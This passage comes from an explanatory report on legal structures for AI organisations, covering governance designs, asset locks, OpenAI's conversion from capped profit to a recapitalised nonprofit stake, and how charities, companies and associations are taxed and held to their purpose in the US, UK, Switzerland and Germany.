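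ICANN turned instead to a narrower role in California law, the designator, an outsider whom the bylaws empower to choose and remove directors. A designator lacks a member's other statutory rights, so ICANN could add the powers it wanted one at a time and set conditions on each. The new bylaws took effect on October 1, 2016, as the government's contract ended.

ICANN's designator is the Empowered Community, an unincorporated association with five participants. Three are policy bodies, one each for general domains such as .com, country domains such as .uk, and numerical addresses. The other two are advisory committees, one representing individual users and the other governments. California law lets an unincorporated association sue in its own name, so the Community can go to court if directors refuse to leave.

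The Community formally appoints every ICANN director except the chief executive, but it has to accept the people put forward by the constituent groups and a nominating committee. Its more important powers are to remove one director or the whole board, reject budgets and strategic plans, and block changes to the most important bylaws. Recalling the board or rejecting a budget normally requires the support of four of the five participants, so two can save a board that the other three want to dismiss. If the Community rejects a budget, a caretaker budget keeps ICANN running.

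An AI nonprofit could easily copy this legal design, but finding the electors would be harder. ICANN's groups had been meeting, voting and arguing with its board for more than a decade before they gained these powers. The OpenAI Foundation's mission is to benefit all of humanity, but no organised group represents humanity as a whole. If a founder chose the electors, that choice would decide much of the outcome in advance.

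Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, suggested that an AI developer issue a golden share, a single share that can outvote all the others, to a perpetual purpose trust. A committee representing the public would govern the trust. Its members would be either randomly selected from the public, much like a jury, or elected by the people the company affects.

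Random selection would stop the committee from choosing its own successors, which Anthropic's trustees can do, and would make it hard for the company to fill the committee with friends. But the proposal is brief and does not explain how often the committee would change, who would advise it or which decisions it would make. Members of the public would need independent experts to judge whether a model was safe, and whoever chose those experts would gain much of the power that random selection was supposed to spread. Even if the committee could outvote every investor, staff could still threaten to leave for a large company ready to hire them, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

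## Who owns the assets, and what happens on a sale, conversion or winding up

The people who control an organisation do not always own its assets. Anthropic's trust elects most of the company's directors but would receive nothing from a sale of the company. A charity's trustees decide how to use all of its property but may not take any of it for themselves. Legal forms differ more in who can take money out of an organisation than in who can put it in.

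### How each form raises money

A share company can raise money by selling equity, and it never has to repay that money. In return, the buyer gets a part of the company's future profits, or of the price if somebody buys the company. This suits AI development because a laboratory may spend heavily for years before it earns anything, and may fail. A loan suits it much less, because a laboratory that borrows $100 million at 8% owes $8 million in interest every year, whether or not its research works.

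Guarantee companies, associations, foundations and American nonprofits have no equity to sell. They can borrow, and those with a steady income often do. American universities, for example, sell bonds to investors who expect tuition fees and donations to cover the interest. Their other money comes from grants, gifts, fees and membership dues, so a large funder can gain influence without having a vote.

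A nonprofit can avoid the problem by owning a share company. The Mozilla Foundation controls Mozilla Corporation, which develops the Firefox browser and earns money from deals with search engines. A nonprofit can also raise equity by letting outsiders invest in its subsidiary, but it then has to share the subsidiary's profits with them.

OpenAI took this route after donations proved too small to fund its plans. OpenAI (2024) put its early cash donations at $137 million, less than a third of it from Elon Musk. Cloud providers added computing credits and discounts. By 2019 OpenAI thought it would need about $10 billion to build AGI, more than 70 times what donors had given in cash.

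### Dividends, pay and sales to insiders

A UK company, with or without shares, can pay dividends only out of accumulated profits, and many guarantee companies' articles forbid them altogether.

A ban on dividends achieves little if insiders can take the money as pay. Suppose five people run a nonprofit laboratory and pay themselves £2 million each for jobs that would earn £300,000 elsewhere. They have taken £8.5 million of its surplus without declaring a dividend. Charity law therefore limits pay to a reasonable amount for the work, and an English charity needs specific authority to pay its trustees.

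Insiders can also take money out by buying assets for less than they are worth. If a laboratory sells a dataset worth £10 million to one of its directors for £2 million, the director gains £8 million. Under section 190 of the UK's Companies Act, the members must approve any sale to a director of property worth more than £100,000, and some sales of less valuable property. This gives little protection if the members and directors are the same few people. In a charitable company, the members' approval has no effect unless the Charity Commission has consented beforehand.

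### Who would receive £100 million

When an organisation winds up, a liquidator normally sells its assets and pays the costs and the creditors. If an English body that tests AI models had £100 million left after that, who received the money would depend on the body's legal form and constitution.

| Form | Who receives the £100 million |
|---|---|
| Share company with 1,000 equal shares | Shareholders, at £100,000 a share |
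| Guarantee company with 100 members and no non-distribution clause | The members, normally £1 million each |
| Guarantee company with a non-distribution clause | A body with a similar purpose, which the articles name or the members choose |
| Charity | Another charity with the same or similar purposes |
| Unincorporated association with 100 members and no rule on the point | The members, normally £1 million each |

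In a share company, the split may be less even than the table suggests, because venture investors usually buy preferred shares. If one investor had paid £50 million for 400 of the 1,000 shares, on terms that let it choose between a refund and a proportional share, it would take the refund, because its proportional share would be only £40 million. The other shareholders would divide the rest.

If a guarantee company still has a non-distribution clause when it is wound up, its members receive none of the assets. But if the founders did not entrench the clause, the members could repeal it, wind up the company a month later and divide the assets among themselves. They have more reason to do this as the assets grow, so repeal is more likely in a company with £100 million than in one with £50,000.

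A charitable company in England needs the Charity Commission's prior consent to change its purposes, its rules on dissolution or its limits on benefits to members and directors. If it stops being a charity, the gifts it received and the income it earned before then must still go to charitable purposes.

The rules on who receives an association's assets when it is wound up vary by country. In Germany, if the statutes do not settle the matter, the members share the assets equally if the association existed solely to serve them. Otherwise, the assets go to the federal state where it is based. In Switzerland, they go to a public authority unless the statutes or the members' meeting choose another recipient. The authority should use them in keeping with the association's purpose as far as possible. French law lets members take back property they contributed, but they may not divide the rest among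 themselves.

### Charitable assets and cy-près

An asset lock keeps property for a purpose even when the people in charge want to release it. The oldest asset lock is in charity law, where the central rule is cy-près, from the Norman French for "as near". If a charity can no longer carry out its purpose, or that purpose is no longer a useful way to spend the money, a court can redirect the assets to a similar one. In England the Charity Commission can also do this.

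A fund for smallpox patients, for example, could pay for treating another infectious disease. Under English law, the court or the Commission must consider the spirit of the original gift, how close the new purpose is to the old one, and whether the new purpose suits present conditions.

American courts apply similar rules. The members of a historical society, the Los Angeles County Pioneer Society, voted to dissolve it and divide up its property. In 1953 California's Supreme Court held that the property was charitable and had to go to another historical body. Opponents of OpenAI's restructuring cited the case in a 2025 petition to California's attorney general. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) argued that the case had no bearing on the company's plans, because OpenAI's nonprofit had received fair value for everything it handed over.

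That reply relies on a limit of the charitable lock, which does not stop a charity from selling its property. The charity must get a proper price and keep the proceeds for its purpose. When Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, became a for-profit business in 1996, two new charitable foundations received assets worth more than $3 billion, so the insurer's value stayed in the charitable sector. In such a conversion, the public relies on whoever sets the price to set it fairly.

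### The UK's community interest company

Founders who want an asset lock and some outside investment can set up a community interest company (CIC), a form Parliament created in 2004 for social enterprises. A CIC can be a share company or a guarantee company, but cannot be a charity. To register one, the founders must satisfy the Regulator of Community Interest Companies that a reasonable person might think its activities benefit the community. The CIC must then report every year on what it has done for that community.

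A CIC may not transfer assets for less than their market value except to another body with an asset lock, such as a charity, or for the community's benefit. If it has shares, it may pay ordinary investors no more than 35% of its distributable profits as dividends. Dividends to certain other asset-locked bodies do not count towards the limit.

When a CIC is wound up, shareholders can recover what they paid for their shares, but any further surplus goes to another asset-locked body. The members cannot vote to turn the CIC back into an ordinary company, though it can become a charity. The regulator can replace directors or apply to a court to wind up the company, but its supervision duties are relatively light and it usually acts on complaints.

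These terms could suit a modest testing business that earns steady fees, but they would not suit a developer that needs billions. An investor who puts £10 million into a risky laboratory hopes to get back far more if it succeeds, and a CIC's winding-up rules prevent that gain.

### Germany's proposed company with bound assets

The proposed German *Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* would restrict payments to members more tightly than the CIC does, but it could pursue any lawful purpose, including selling software or making machine parts. Under a draft that a group of German law professors published in 2024, members would run the business and vote as owners do, but could never take out its profits or its growth in value. A member who left would get back no more than their original contribution. If the company dissolved, its remaining assets would go to another body with the same kind of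 asset lock.

Supporters mainly want to help founders who want a successor to run the business without having to buy it. Some companies already use contracts to get a similar result. In 2018 the Berlin search engine Ecosia gave a foundation a share with a veto over any sale of the company. Opponents, including groups that represent family businesses, argue that foundations already meet the need and that a permanent lock would burden later generations. A company whose members can never profit from its growth would also struggle to attract equity investors, so an AI developer with this form would have to rely on loans and its own earnings.

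In their coalition agreement of April 2025, Germany's governing parties promised to introduce the company with bound assets. The previous government had made the same promise in 2021. Creating the form requires an act of parliament, and in 2025 it was still a proposal.

### OpenAI's capped-profit arm

OpenAI tried to combine an asset lock with venture capital. In 2019 its nonprofit moved assets into a new for-profit partnership in exchange for an equity stake, which OpenAI says matched an independent valuation of those assets. The partnership capped returns for the nonprofit's stake, as it did for investors and employees. The nonprofit also kept a residual claim to any profits beyond all of these caps.

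OpenAI (2019) capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment when it announced the partnership. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have earned $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. On that forecast, the nonprofit's residual claim was the most valuable.

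The value of that claim depended on caps that were not public. OpenAI expected later investors to accept lower multiples than 100. The forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* explains that OpenAI negotiated these later caps investor by investor, and that Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in single digits. But in 2023 The Economist reported a rule change that would raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would exceed 600 times within ten years, and OpenAI would have to make much more profit before the nonprofit received anything.

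Meanwhile the nonprofit came to spend little of its own money. Fortune (2026) found in the nonprofit's tax filings that its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019. The OpenAI Foundation's return for 2024 shows gross receipts of only $691,271. The charity held a claim on a business that might become one of the most valuable in the world, but it could not make grants out of that claim.

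### From the December 2024 plan to the May 2025 reversal

By late 2024 the caps on returns were making it harder for OpenAI to raise money. OpenAI told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it. The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* also says that a limit on returns risked putting off investors who wanted a large gain.

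OpenAI's December 2024 plan was to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit would give up control and exchange its interests for some of those shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers. Not For Private Gain cites reports from January 2025 that put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion. That was 19% of OpenAI's most recent valuation, $157 billion, but about 9% of the $340 billion valuation at which it was reportedly raising new money.

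In February Musk bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit. OpenAI dismissed the bid as a sham by a competitor, and may have been right about the motive. But critics could now cite a figure more than three times the reported value of the proposed stake.

OpenAI (2025) announced in May that the nonprofit would keep control. The reversal concerned votes but left the financial part of the plan largely in place. Altman wrote to employees that OpenAI would replace the caps with "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock", so the nonprofit would still lose its claim to everything above the caps. He thought the capped structure had made sense when one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many AGI companies.

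Altman also wrote that the change was "not a sale". That description affected the price because buyers normally pay extra for control of a company. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the valuation of the nonprofit's assets did not need to include this premium, since control would not change hands.

### The October 2025 recapitalisation

The exchange closed on October 28, 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the Foundation's 26% of OpenAI Group was worth about $130 billion and Microsoft's 27% about $135 billion. These figures imply a value of about $500 billion for the whole company.

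The extra shares that OpenAI promised the Foundation depend on a warrant, a right to obtain shares later. The warrant requires the share price to rise tenfold over 15 years, an average of about 17% a year. OpenAI says the Foundation gets more shares the further the price is then above that target. Suppose a share costs $1 today and the warrant covers 100 shares at a set price of $10. If the price reaches $15, the warrant is worth $500, or about 33 shares. At $20 it is worth $1,000, or 50 shares. At $9 it is worth nothing. OpenAI has not published the real number of shares.

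OpenAI had to satisfy two attorneys general because its nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters and assets in California. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the transaction. One of her aims was to make sure the nonprofit got fair financial treatment, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described concessions that "ensure charitable assets are used for their intended purpose" in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

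Both officials agreed, on conditions, not to object to the deal, but neither formally approved it. The California Attorney General's agreement relies on OpenAI's representations and on the recapitalisation being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. It contains no valuation and does not explain why 26% was the right figure.

The agreement also covers future deals. The Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of these steps:

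- a change of control of OpenAI Group
- a change to the Group's mission
- a charter amendment that ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint the Group's directors or materially weakens its special Class N shares
- a move of either body's headquarters out of California

The 21 days start only once the notice contains all the material facts. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal and charge the reasonable cost to the Foundation. The clause gives the state time to act but not a veto, so the attorney general would have to use existing powers under charity law to stop a deal.

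The list does not include a sale of the Foundation's ordinary shares. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% and still control the Group's board through its Class N stock. A full sale might make the Foundation more independent of the share price, but the body controlling outside investors' company would then have no financial stake in it.

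A stock market listing would make such sales much easier. OpenAI submitted a confidential draft of the necessary filing in June 2026 but had not decided on timing, as Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*.

### What the Foundation now owns

On December 1, 2026, the New York Times reported on the first tax filing since the restructuring. According to Slashdot's extract, the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares at the end of 2025. The total of $167 billion made the Foundation the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. It had begun the year with about $14 million on hand.

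The recapitalisation turned the Foundation's capped stake and residual claim, which were uncertain rights, into shares with a market value, so the $167 billion rise in its assets over the year overstates how much richer it became. The shares are still hard to spend. The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.02% of its assets at the end of the year. Grants have since grown quickly. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same filing, says the Foundation approved $1 billion in commitments over the past eight months and has paid out several hundred million of that. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation promised to spend $25 billion on health and on protecting society from AI's risks, but gave no deadline.

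### Did the charity get a fair price?

The charity gave up a claim that would pay little or nothing if OpenAI did moderately well and an enormous amount if it did extremely well. In return it got a fixed proportion of the company, however well OpenAI did. To see why people disagree about the exchange, suppose the caps entitled investors and employees to $500 billion in total before the charity received anything. The real figure is secret, and this simple model ignores the charity's small capped stake and the new warrant.

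| Total value to divide | Charity's share under the caps | Charity's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $0 | $104 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The charity gains from the exchange if OpenAI ends up worth less than $676 billion and loses if it ends up worth more. If the only possible outcomes were $400 billion and $5 trillion, the charity's old claim would have been worth more on average than what it received in exchange once the chance of the larger outcome exceeded about 3%. A fair price depends heavily on how likely an extreme success is, and people in AI disagree widely about that.

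Critics take that possibility seriously, as OpenAI did in 2019. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argues that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion, and so received far too little. *Not For Private Gain* is more cautious. It puts the old stake at about 2% of the equity plus all profits above the caps, and argues that the public loses from the deal unless the new stake and warrant together match the expected value of those rights. It describes a match as unlikely, but says a full assessment is impossible without the details of the caps and the warrant.

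The warrant makes up for some of the charity's loss only if the share price rises tenfold, which would value OpenAI at about $5 trillion unless it issues many new shares. In the model, the charity is worse off at every company value between $676 billion and that point, and the warrant adds nothing in that range. The tax filing suggests that the warrant is still valuable, if the $26.8 billion in share rights refers to it, as IT之家's account implies.

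OpenAI's best reply is that the two columns of the table should use different totals. If investors would not have funded the capped structure, the company would have grown more slowly and the residual claim might never have paid out. A charity entitled to everything above $500 billion would get $100 billion from a company worth $600 billion, while a 26% stake in a company worth $1 trillion is worth $260 billion. The charity can also use money soon, and OpenAI stresses that the charity now has a path to major resources "before AGI arrives", when grants for safety research could still make a difference.

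The outcome was also much better for the charity than the stake first discussed. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *OpenAI*, with Tyler Whitmer, one of the campaigners behind Not For Private Gain, the original proposal was worth roughly 10% to 20% of the company, and the attorneys general hired their own financial advisers to confirm that the final deal was fair.

The charity's advisers matter because it had no fully separate negotiator. OpenAI says that independent advisers helped the nonprofit's board and that its directors approved the terms unanimously. But nearly all of those directors also sat on the Group's board, and the Group needed the deal to raise money. Publishing the old caps, the warrant's terms and the advisers' valuations would let outsiders check the price without reopening the transaction.

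## How each form is taxed

Tax depends more on an organisation's purpose and activities than on its legal form. Suppose two English guarantee companies each make a £1 million surplus from testing AI models. If one is a charity and the testing is part of its charitable work, it pays no corporation tax on the surplus. The other, which is not a charity, would normally pay £250,000.

Legal form can still rule out a tax status or make it easier to get. In the United States, a public benefit corporation (PBC) with private investors cannot be a tax-exempt charity, because a charity's earnings may not go to its owners. The IRS exempts a limited liability company only if all its members are charities or public bodies. In the United Kingdom, a charitable incorporated organisation is always a charity. A community interest company cannot get charity tax relief.

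### PBCs pay ordinary corporate tax

A PBC pays federal tax at 21% of its profits, the same as any other American company, despite its public purpose. States can add their own tax. The PBC can deduct its spending on safety research as a business cost, but its deductions for gifts are limited. Since 2026, companies have been able to deduct only the part of their charitable giving above 1% of taxable income, up to a ceiling of 10%. If a PBC with $1 billion of taxable income gives away $50 million, it can deduct $40 million.

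Exemption from income tax is worth little to a laboratory that makes no profit. An ordinary company can also carry its losses forward and use them to offset up to 80% of its taxable income in a later year. A laboratory that loses $5 billion one year and earns $5 billion the next would owe tax on only $1 billion, which comes to $210 million. For a laboratory in its early years, the ability to sell shares is usually worth far more than a tax exemption.

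### Charities, social welfare bodies and trade associations

The three American tax exemptions that matter most for AI bodies are named after paragraphs of section 501(c) of the tax code. All three exempt an organisation's income, except profits from unrelated business, but they differ in the benefits donors receive and the activities the organisation may carry out.

| | Charity, 501(c)(3) | Social welfare body, 501(c)(4) | Trade association, 501(c)(6) |
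|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts and dues | Donors can deduct gifts | Donors cannot deduct gifts | Businesses can usually deduct dues, except the part spent on lobbying |
| Lobbying | Limited | Unlimited if it serves the body's purpose | Unlimited if it serves the industry |
| Election campaigns | Banned | Allowed if not the main activity | Allowed if not the main activity |
| Private benefit | No profits for insiders, and only incidental benefit to other private interests | No profits for insiders, and must mainly serve the community | No profits for insiders, but may serve an industry's common interests |

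A charity may not make lobbying a "substantial part" of its work. Because that test is vague, most charities can choose a dollar limit on lobbying spending instead. The limit rises with a charity's budget, up to $1 million a year for charities that spend $17 million or more on their work. Some groups therefore set up a second body for lobbying. The Center for AI Safety, a research charity, has a sister organisation with 501(c)(4) status.

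If a charity or social welfare body overpays an insider, the insider owes a penalty tax. For example, a director who gets $2 million for a job worth $300,000 owes 25% of the $1.7 million excess, or $425,000, and must also return the excess. A director who does not return it in time owes a further 200% of the excess.

Deductible gifts are especially valuable to people who own shares that have risen in price. Aprill reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire* that the founders of Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to give large amounts of stock to charity after the companies go public. Suppose a founder has shares worth $100 million that cost almost nothing. Selling them first would incur about $23.8 million in federal tax. A founder who gives the shares directly to a charity avoids that tax and can deduct the full $100 million from other income, within annual limits,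 which could save about another $35 million. Aprill reports that some members of Congress object to the lost revenue, especially from the gain that is never taxed.

A donor who gives shares to a social welfare body also avoids tax on the gain but gets no deduction. The body, however, can own any percentage of a company. For example, the Holdfast Collective, a 501(c)(4) organisation, owns 98% of Patagonia's stock, and the company's purpose trust owns the rest. A private foundation could not have kept such a large stake under the ordinary rules.

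### Tax on unrelated business

An exempt body pays tax on profits from any business that it carries on regularly and that does not contribute importantly to its exempt purpose. Spending the profits on that purpose does not make the business related to it. A research charity that makes a $1 million profit from renting out spare computing time owes about $210,000, because exempt corporations pay the same 21% rate as a PBC. A charity can also lose its exemption if its unrelated business grows too large.

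A charity that tests a developer's model for a fee, and gives the results only to that developer, may owe tax on the profit, because Treasury regulations exclude the ordinary testing of commercial products from "scientific" research. It has a much better case for exemption if it develops new tests and publishes what it finds.

The tax code also treats "testing for public safety" as a charitable purpose. Congress added it in 1954, after a court refused exemption to Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical goods for manufacturers. An AI testing body could try to claim exemption on this ground, but donors cannot deduct gifts to a body that qualifies only on this ground. A body that expects to rely on donations would do better to qualify as scientific or educational.

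Charities generally pay no unrelated business income tax on dividends, interest, royalties or gains on shares. A charity can therefore put a commercial business in a share company, which pays corporate tax on its profits and can distribute the rest to the charity as tax-free dividends. If the business is a partnership, the charity must count its share of any unrelated profits as its own business income. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, when its for-profit arm still had capped returns, shows no unrelated business revenue.

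### Public charities and private foundations

American tax law divides 501(c)(3) organisations into public charities and private foundations. A new charity is a private foundation unless it shows that it qualifies as a public charity. Churches, schools and hospitals qualify because of what they do, and many others qualify because they get enough of their money from the public.

Under the main public support test, at least a third of a charity's support over five years must come from the public or government. Gifts from any one private donor count towards that third only up to 2% of total support, but gifts from government and other publicly supported charities count in full.

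Suppose an AI safety charity receives $10 million over five years, $6 million from one wealthy donor and $4 million from thousands of small donors. Only $200,000 of the large gift counts as public support, so the total is $4.2 million, or 42%, and the charity passes. If the wealthy donor had given $9 million and the others $1 million, public support would be 12%. The charity could then qualify only under a looser test, which requires at least 10% and other evidence of public involvement, such as continuing efforts to raise money from the public.

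Private foundations face stricter rules because a few people usually fund and control them:

- They must generally spend about 5% of the value of their investments on charitable work each year.
- They pay a tax of 1.39% on their investment income.
- They may not do most kinds of business with insiders, even at a fair price.
- They can do almost no lobbying.

Private foundations also face a limit on owning businesses. Congress introduced it in 1969 because it was concerned that rich families were using foundations to keep control of their companies while charity received little. The IRS's *Excess business holdings of private foundation defined* puts the general limit at 20% of a company's voting stock, less the percentage held by the foundation's insiders. These insiders, legally called disqualified persons, include the foundation's managers, large donors and their families.

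### A private foundation with 26% of a $500 billion company

Suppose a private foundation owns 26% of a company worth $500 billion, every share has one vote, and no insider owns any shares. The foundation is six percentage points over the limit:

- Excess holding: 26% − 20% = 6%
- Value of the excess: 6% × $500 billion = $30 billion
- First-tier tax: 10% × $30 billion = $3 billion

The foundation would owe the $3 billion for each year it was over the limit. If it still did not sell the excess, it could owe a second-tier tax of 200%, or $60 billion. A foundation that receives shares as a gift normally has five years to sell the excess before these taxes apply, and the IRS can allow another five for an unusually large or complex holding.

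The result depends on who else owns shares. If insiders held 3%, the foundation's limit would fall to 17%, and the first-tier tax would rise to $4.5 billion. If unrelated people effectively controlled the company, the limit could be 35%, and the foundation would owe nothing.

This simple calculation would not work for OpenAI, because the tax rules normally measure voting stock by its power to elect directors. If the OpenAI Foundation were a private foundation, the IRS could treat it as holding nearly all the votes, because it appoints the Group's whole board.

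Congress created a narrow exception in 2018, largely for Newman's Own, the food company that the actor Paul Newman left to his foundation. A private foundation may own all of a business if it did not buy the voting stock and the business gives all its profits to charity. The business must also be independent of the foundation's large donors, and a majority of the foundation's directors must not be directors or officers of the business. The OpenAI Foundation could not use this exception, because other investors own most of the Group and the two boards largely overlap.

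A private foundation can also own a business whose work itself carries out the foundation's charitable purpose. OpenAI could argue that its business qualifies. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) analysed OpenAI as a group of entities built to advance a tax-exempt charity's purposes, and in its 2024 return OpenAI described each of its related organisations as "legally bound" to pursue the mission. The IRS could reply that selling chatbot subscriptions to businesses is ordinary commerce, whatever the seller's charter requires.

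### Why the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity

The OpenAI Foundation avoids these questions because it is a public charity. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that its founders had believed a public charity would be the most effective way to pursue the mission. After the October 2025 restructuring, some commentators thought the nonprofit had become a private foundation, but Aprill concludes in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that it still qualifies as a public charity.

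The nonprofit's 2024 return includes a calculation under the main public support test:

| 2020 to 2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Gifts and grants received | $7,693,730 |
| Investment income | $1,175,096 |
| Total support | $8,868,826 |
| Public support | 86.75% |

Nearly all the gifts arrived in 2020 (about $2.7 million) and 2023 (about $5.0 million). OpenAI deducted nothing for large donors. This implies either that no private donor gave more than about $177,000 (2% of total support) over the five years, or that any larger gifts came from government or publicly supported charities.

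A charity that passes the test in one year keeps its status for the next, so the 2024 result also covered 2025, when the restructuring closed. The Foundation's shareholding has little direct effect on the calculation, because it received the shares in exchange for interests it already owned, so they were not a gift, and the test ignores gains on selling such assets. The Foundation can therefore qualify on the basis of less than $8 million in donations while holding $167 billion of shares and rights to shares.

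This basis could weaken as the Foundation turns its shares into other investments, because the test counts interest and dividends. Suppose it sold $10 billion of shares and bought bonds paying 4%. The sale itself would not count, but the $400 million a year in interest would. The Foundation would then need about $200 million a year in qualifying public support to stay above one third, or about $44 million to meet the looser 10% test. Its 2024 return shows only $4,433 in gifts, though it might find another route to public charity status.

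The OpenAI Foundation's tax classification exempts it from the rule that private foundations pay out 5% of their investments each year, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). On $130 billion of investments, that rule would require about $6.5 billion a year, roughly 160 times what the Foundation gave away in 2025. A New York Times report quoted by Slashdot notes that the Foundation has more assets than the largest private foundations, the Lilly Endowment and the Gates Foundation, which must follow the rule.

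Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, a private foundation in California, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that OpenAI's early grants were "an embarrassingly small amount of money" for an organisation with its resources. But making the OpenAI Foundation a private foundation would be a poor way to force it to give more, because unless an exception applied, the limit on business holdings would push it to give up its control of OpenAI. Many critics of its grants fought to preserve that control. Congress could avoid this conflict by applying a payout rule to very large public charities without the ownership limit.

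Other countries allow foundations to control large companies permanently. The Chronicle of Philanthropy compares OpenAI's structure with Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the drug company Novo Nordisk and uses the income for research and health grants. Critics told the publication that the Danish foundation has a fully independent board and makes large, predictable grants each year. Neither the board's independence nor the grants depend on an American-style limit on how much of a business a foundation may own.

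### United Kingdom: members' money and trading subsidiaries

A British guarantee company that is not a charity pays corporation tax on the same terms as a share company. The rate is 19% on profits of up to £50,000 and 25% on profits above £250,000, and it rises gradually in between. An unincorporated association also pays corporation tax, even though it is not a legal person. Simple gifts are usually not taxable because the organisation has not earned them by trading, but a grant that pays the running costs of a testing business normally counts as business income.

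Money from members can be exempt from tax under the mutual trading rule, which rests on the idea that people cannot make a profit from themselves. Suppose ten developers pay £12 million into a guarantee company that tests their models, and the tests cost £10 million. The £2 million left over is not taxable if the members who paid are also the ones entitled to get it back. The company would still owe tax on its bank interest and on profits from testing models for non-members.

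Many founders want an asset lock, which prevents members from ever receiving the surplus, even when the company closes. A company with an asset lock in its articles will usually fail the test for mutual trading, so its founders may have to choose between reassuring the public with a lock and saving tax on members' fees. Trade associations can also make an arrangement with HMRC, the British tax authority, under which the association pays tax on its surplus and its members can deduct their subscriptions.

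A charity pays no tax on grants, donations or most investment income that it spends on its charitable purposes. It can also trade tax-free if the trade carries out one of those purposes, as when a university charges for courses. Through Gift Aid, it can reclaim 25p from the government for each £1 that an individual taxpayer gives.

A charity's annual income from other trading is tax-free only up to a quarter of its total income or £80,000, whichever is less, although very small charities may earn up to £8,000 tax-free. A charity that wants to sell commercial tests on a larger scale normally sets up a share company, owns all the shares and has the company donate its profits to the charity.

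If the subsidiary makes a taxable profit of £10 million and donates all of it to the charity within nine months of the end of its financial year, it can reduce its corporation tax to nothing. If it keeps £2 million to buy computers, it owes £500,000 before any other reliefs. The subsidiary can donate only what company law allows it to distribute, so losses from earlier years can stop it giving away the whole profit. The arrangement suits a steady business better than a fast-growing one that needs to keep its earnings.

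### Switzerland and Germany

A Swiss association pays no tax on its members' dues but normally pays tax on its other profits. The federal rate is 4.25%, half the rate for companies, and cantons and communes add their own taxes. An association can get a full exemption if it serves the public and commits its profits exclusively and irrevocably to that purpose. An industry association that mainly helps its members would not qualify. An exempt body may own a large stake in a business, but only if keeping the business is less important than the public purpose and the body does not manage it. An association that owned an AI developer and decided when it could release its models would have difficulty meeting that condition.

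Germany exempts companies, associations and foundations that serve the public selflessly, exclusively and directly. They must still pay tax on commercial activities unrelated to that purpose once gross income from those activities exceeds €50,000 a year. Corporation tax and its surcharge come to 15.825%, and local trade tax usually brings the total to around 30%. Research bodies funded mainly by grants or contract research pay no tax on income from their research, but this relief does not cover work that only applies established scientific knowledge. Such a body could therefore develop a new way to detect deception in AI models without paying tax on the income, but would owe tax if it then sold the test as a routine service.

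### The same surplus in five organisations

The table assumes that an organisation has a surplus of 10 million dollars or pounds, all from one source. It uses 2026 rates and leaves out American state taxes. "Testing fees" are fees for routine tests that developers buy for their own commercial use. The British charity carries out these tests through a subsidiary that donates all its profits in time.

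| Organisation | Grants | Member dues | Testing fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public benefit corporation | $2.1 million | $2.1 million | $2.1 million |
| US nonprofit corporation, 501(c)(3) public charity | $0 | $0 | $2.1 million, or $0 if the testing serves its purpose |
| US nonprofit corporation, 501(c)(6) trade association | $0 | $0 | $2.1 million, or $0 if the testing serves the whole industry |
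| UK guarantee company, not a charity | £0 for simple gifts, £2.5 million if they fund a business | £0 if mutual trading applies, otherwise up to £2.5 million | £2.5 million |
| UK guarantee company, charity with a trading subsidiary | £0 | £0 | £0 |

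## Who can enforce the purpose

A tax authority can withdraw an exemption from an organisation that stops serving the public, but that only costs the organisation money. Somebody usually has to go to court or to a regulator to make it return to its purpose. Courts hear only people with standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim, and each legal form gives standing to different people.

| Form | Who can act | What they must show | Usual remedy |
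|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware public benefit corporation | Shareholders above a threshold | The directors failed to balance the three interests | A court order, seldom damages |
| UK guarantee company | Any member, with a court's permission | A director broke a duty to the company | Repayment to the company, or an order to stop |
| Swiss association | Any member who did not agree to the decision | The decision breaks the law or the statutes | The court cancels the decision |
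| American charity | The state attorney general, directors and some donors | Misuse of charitable assets or breach of duty | Repayment to the charity, removal of directors |
| English charity | The Charity Commission, the Attorney General, and interested people with permission | Misconduct, mismanagement or breach of trust | Removal of trustees, protection or repayment of assets |
| Swiss foundation | The supervisory authority | The board departed from the law or the deed | Instructions to the board, dismissal of directors |
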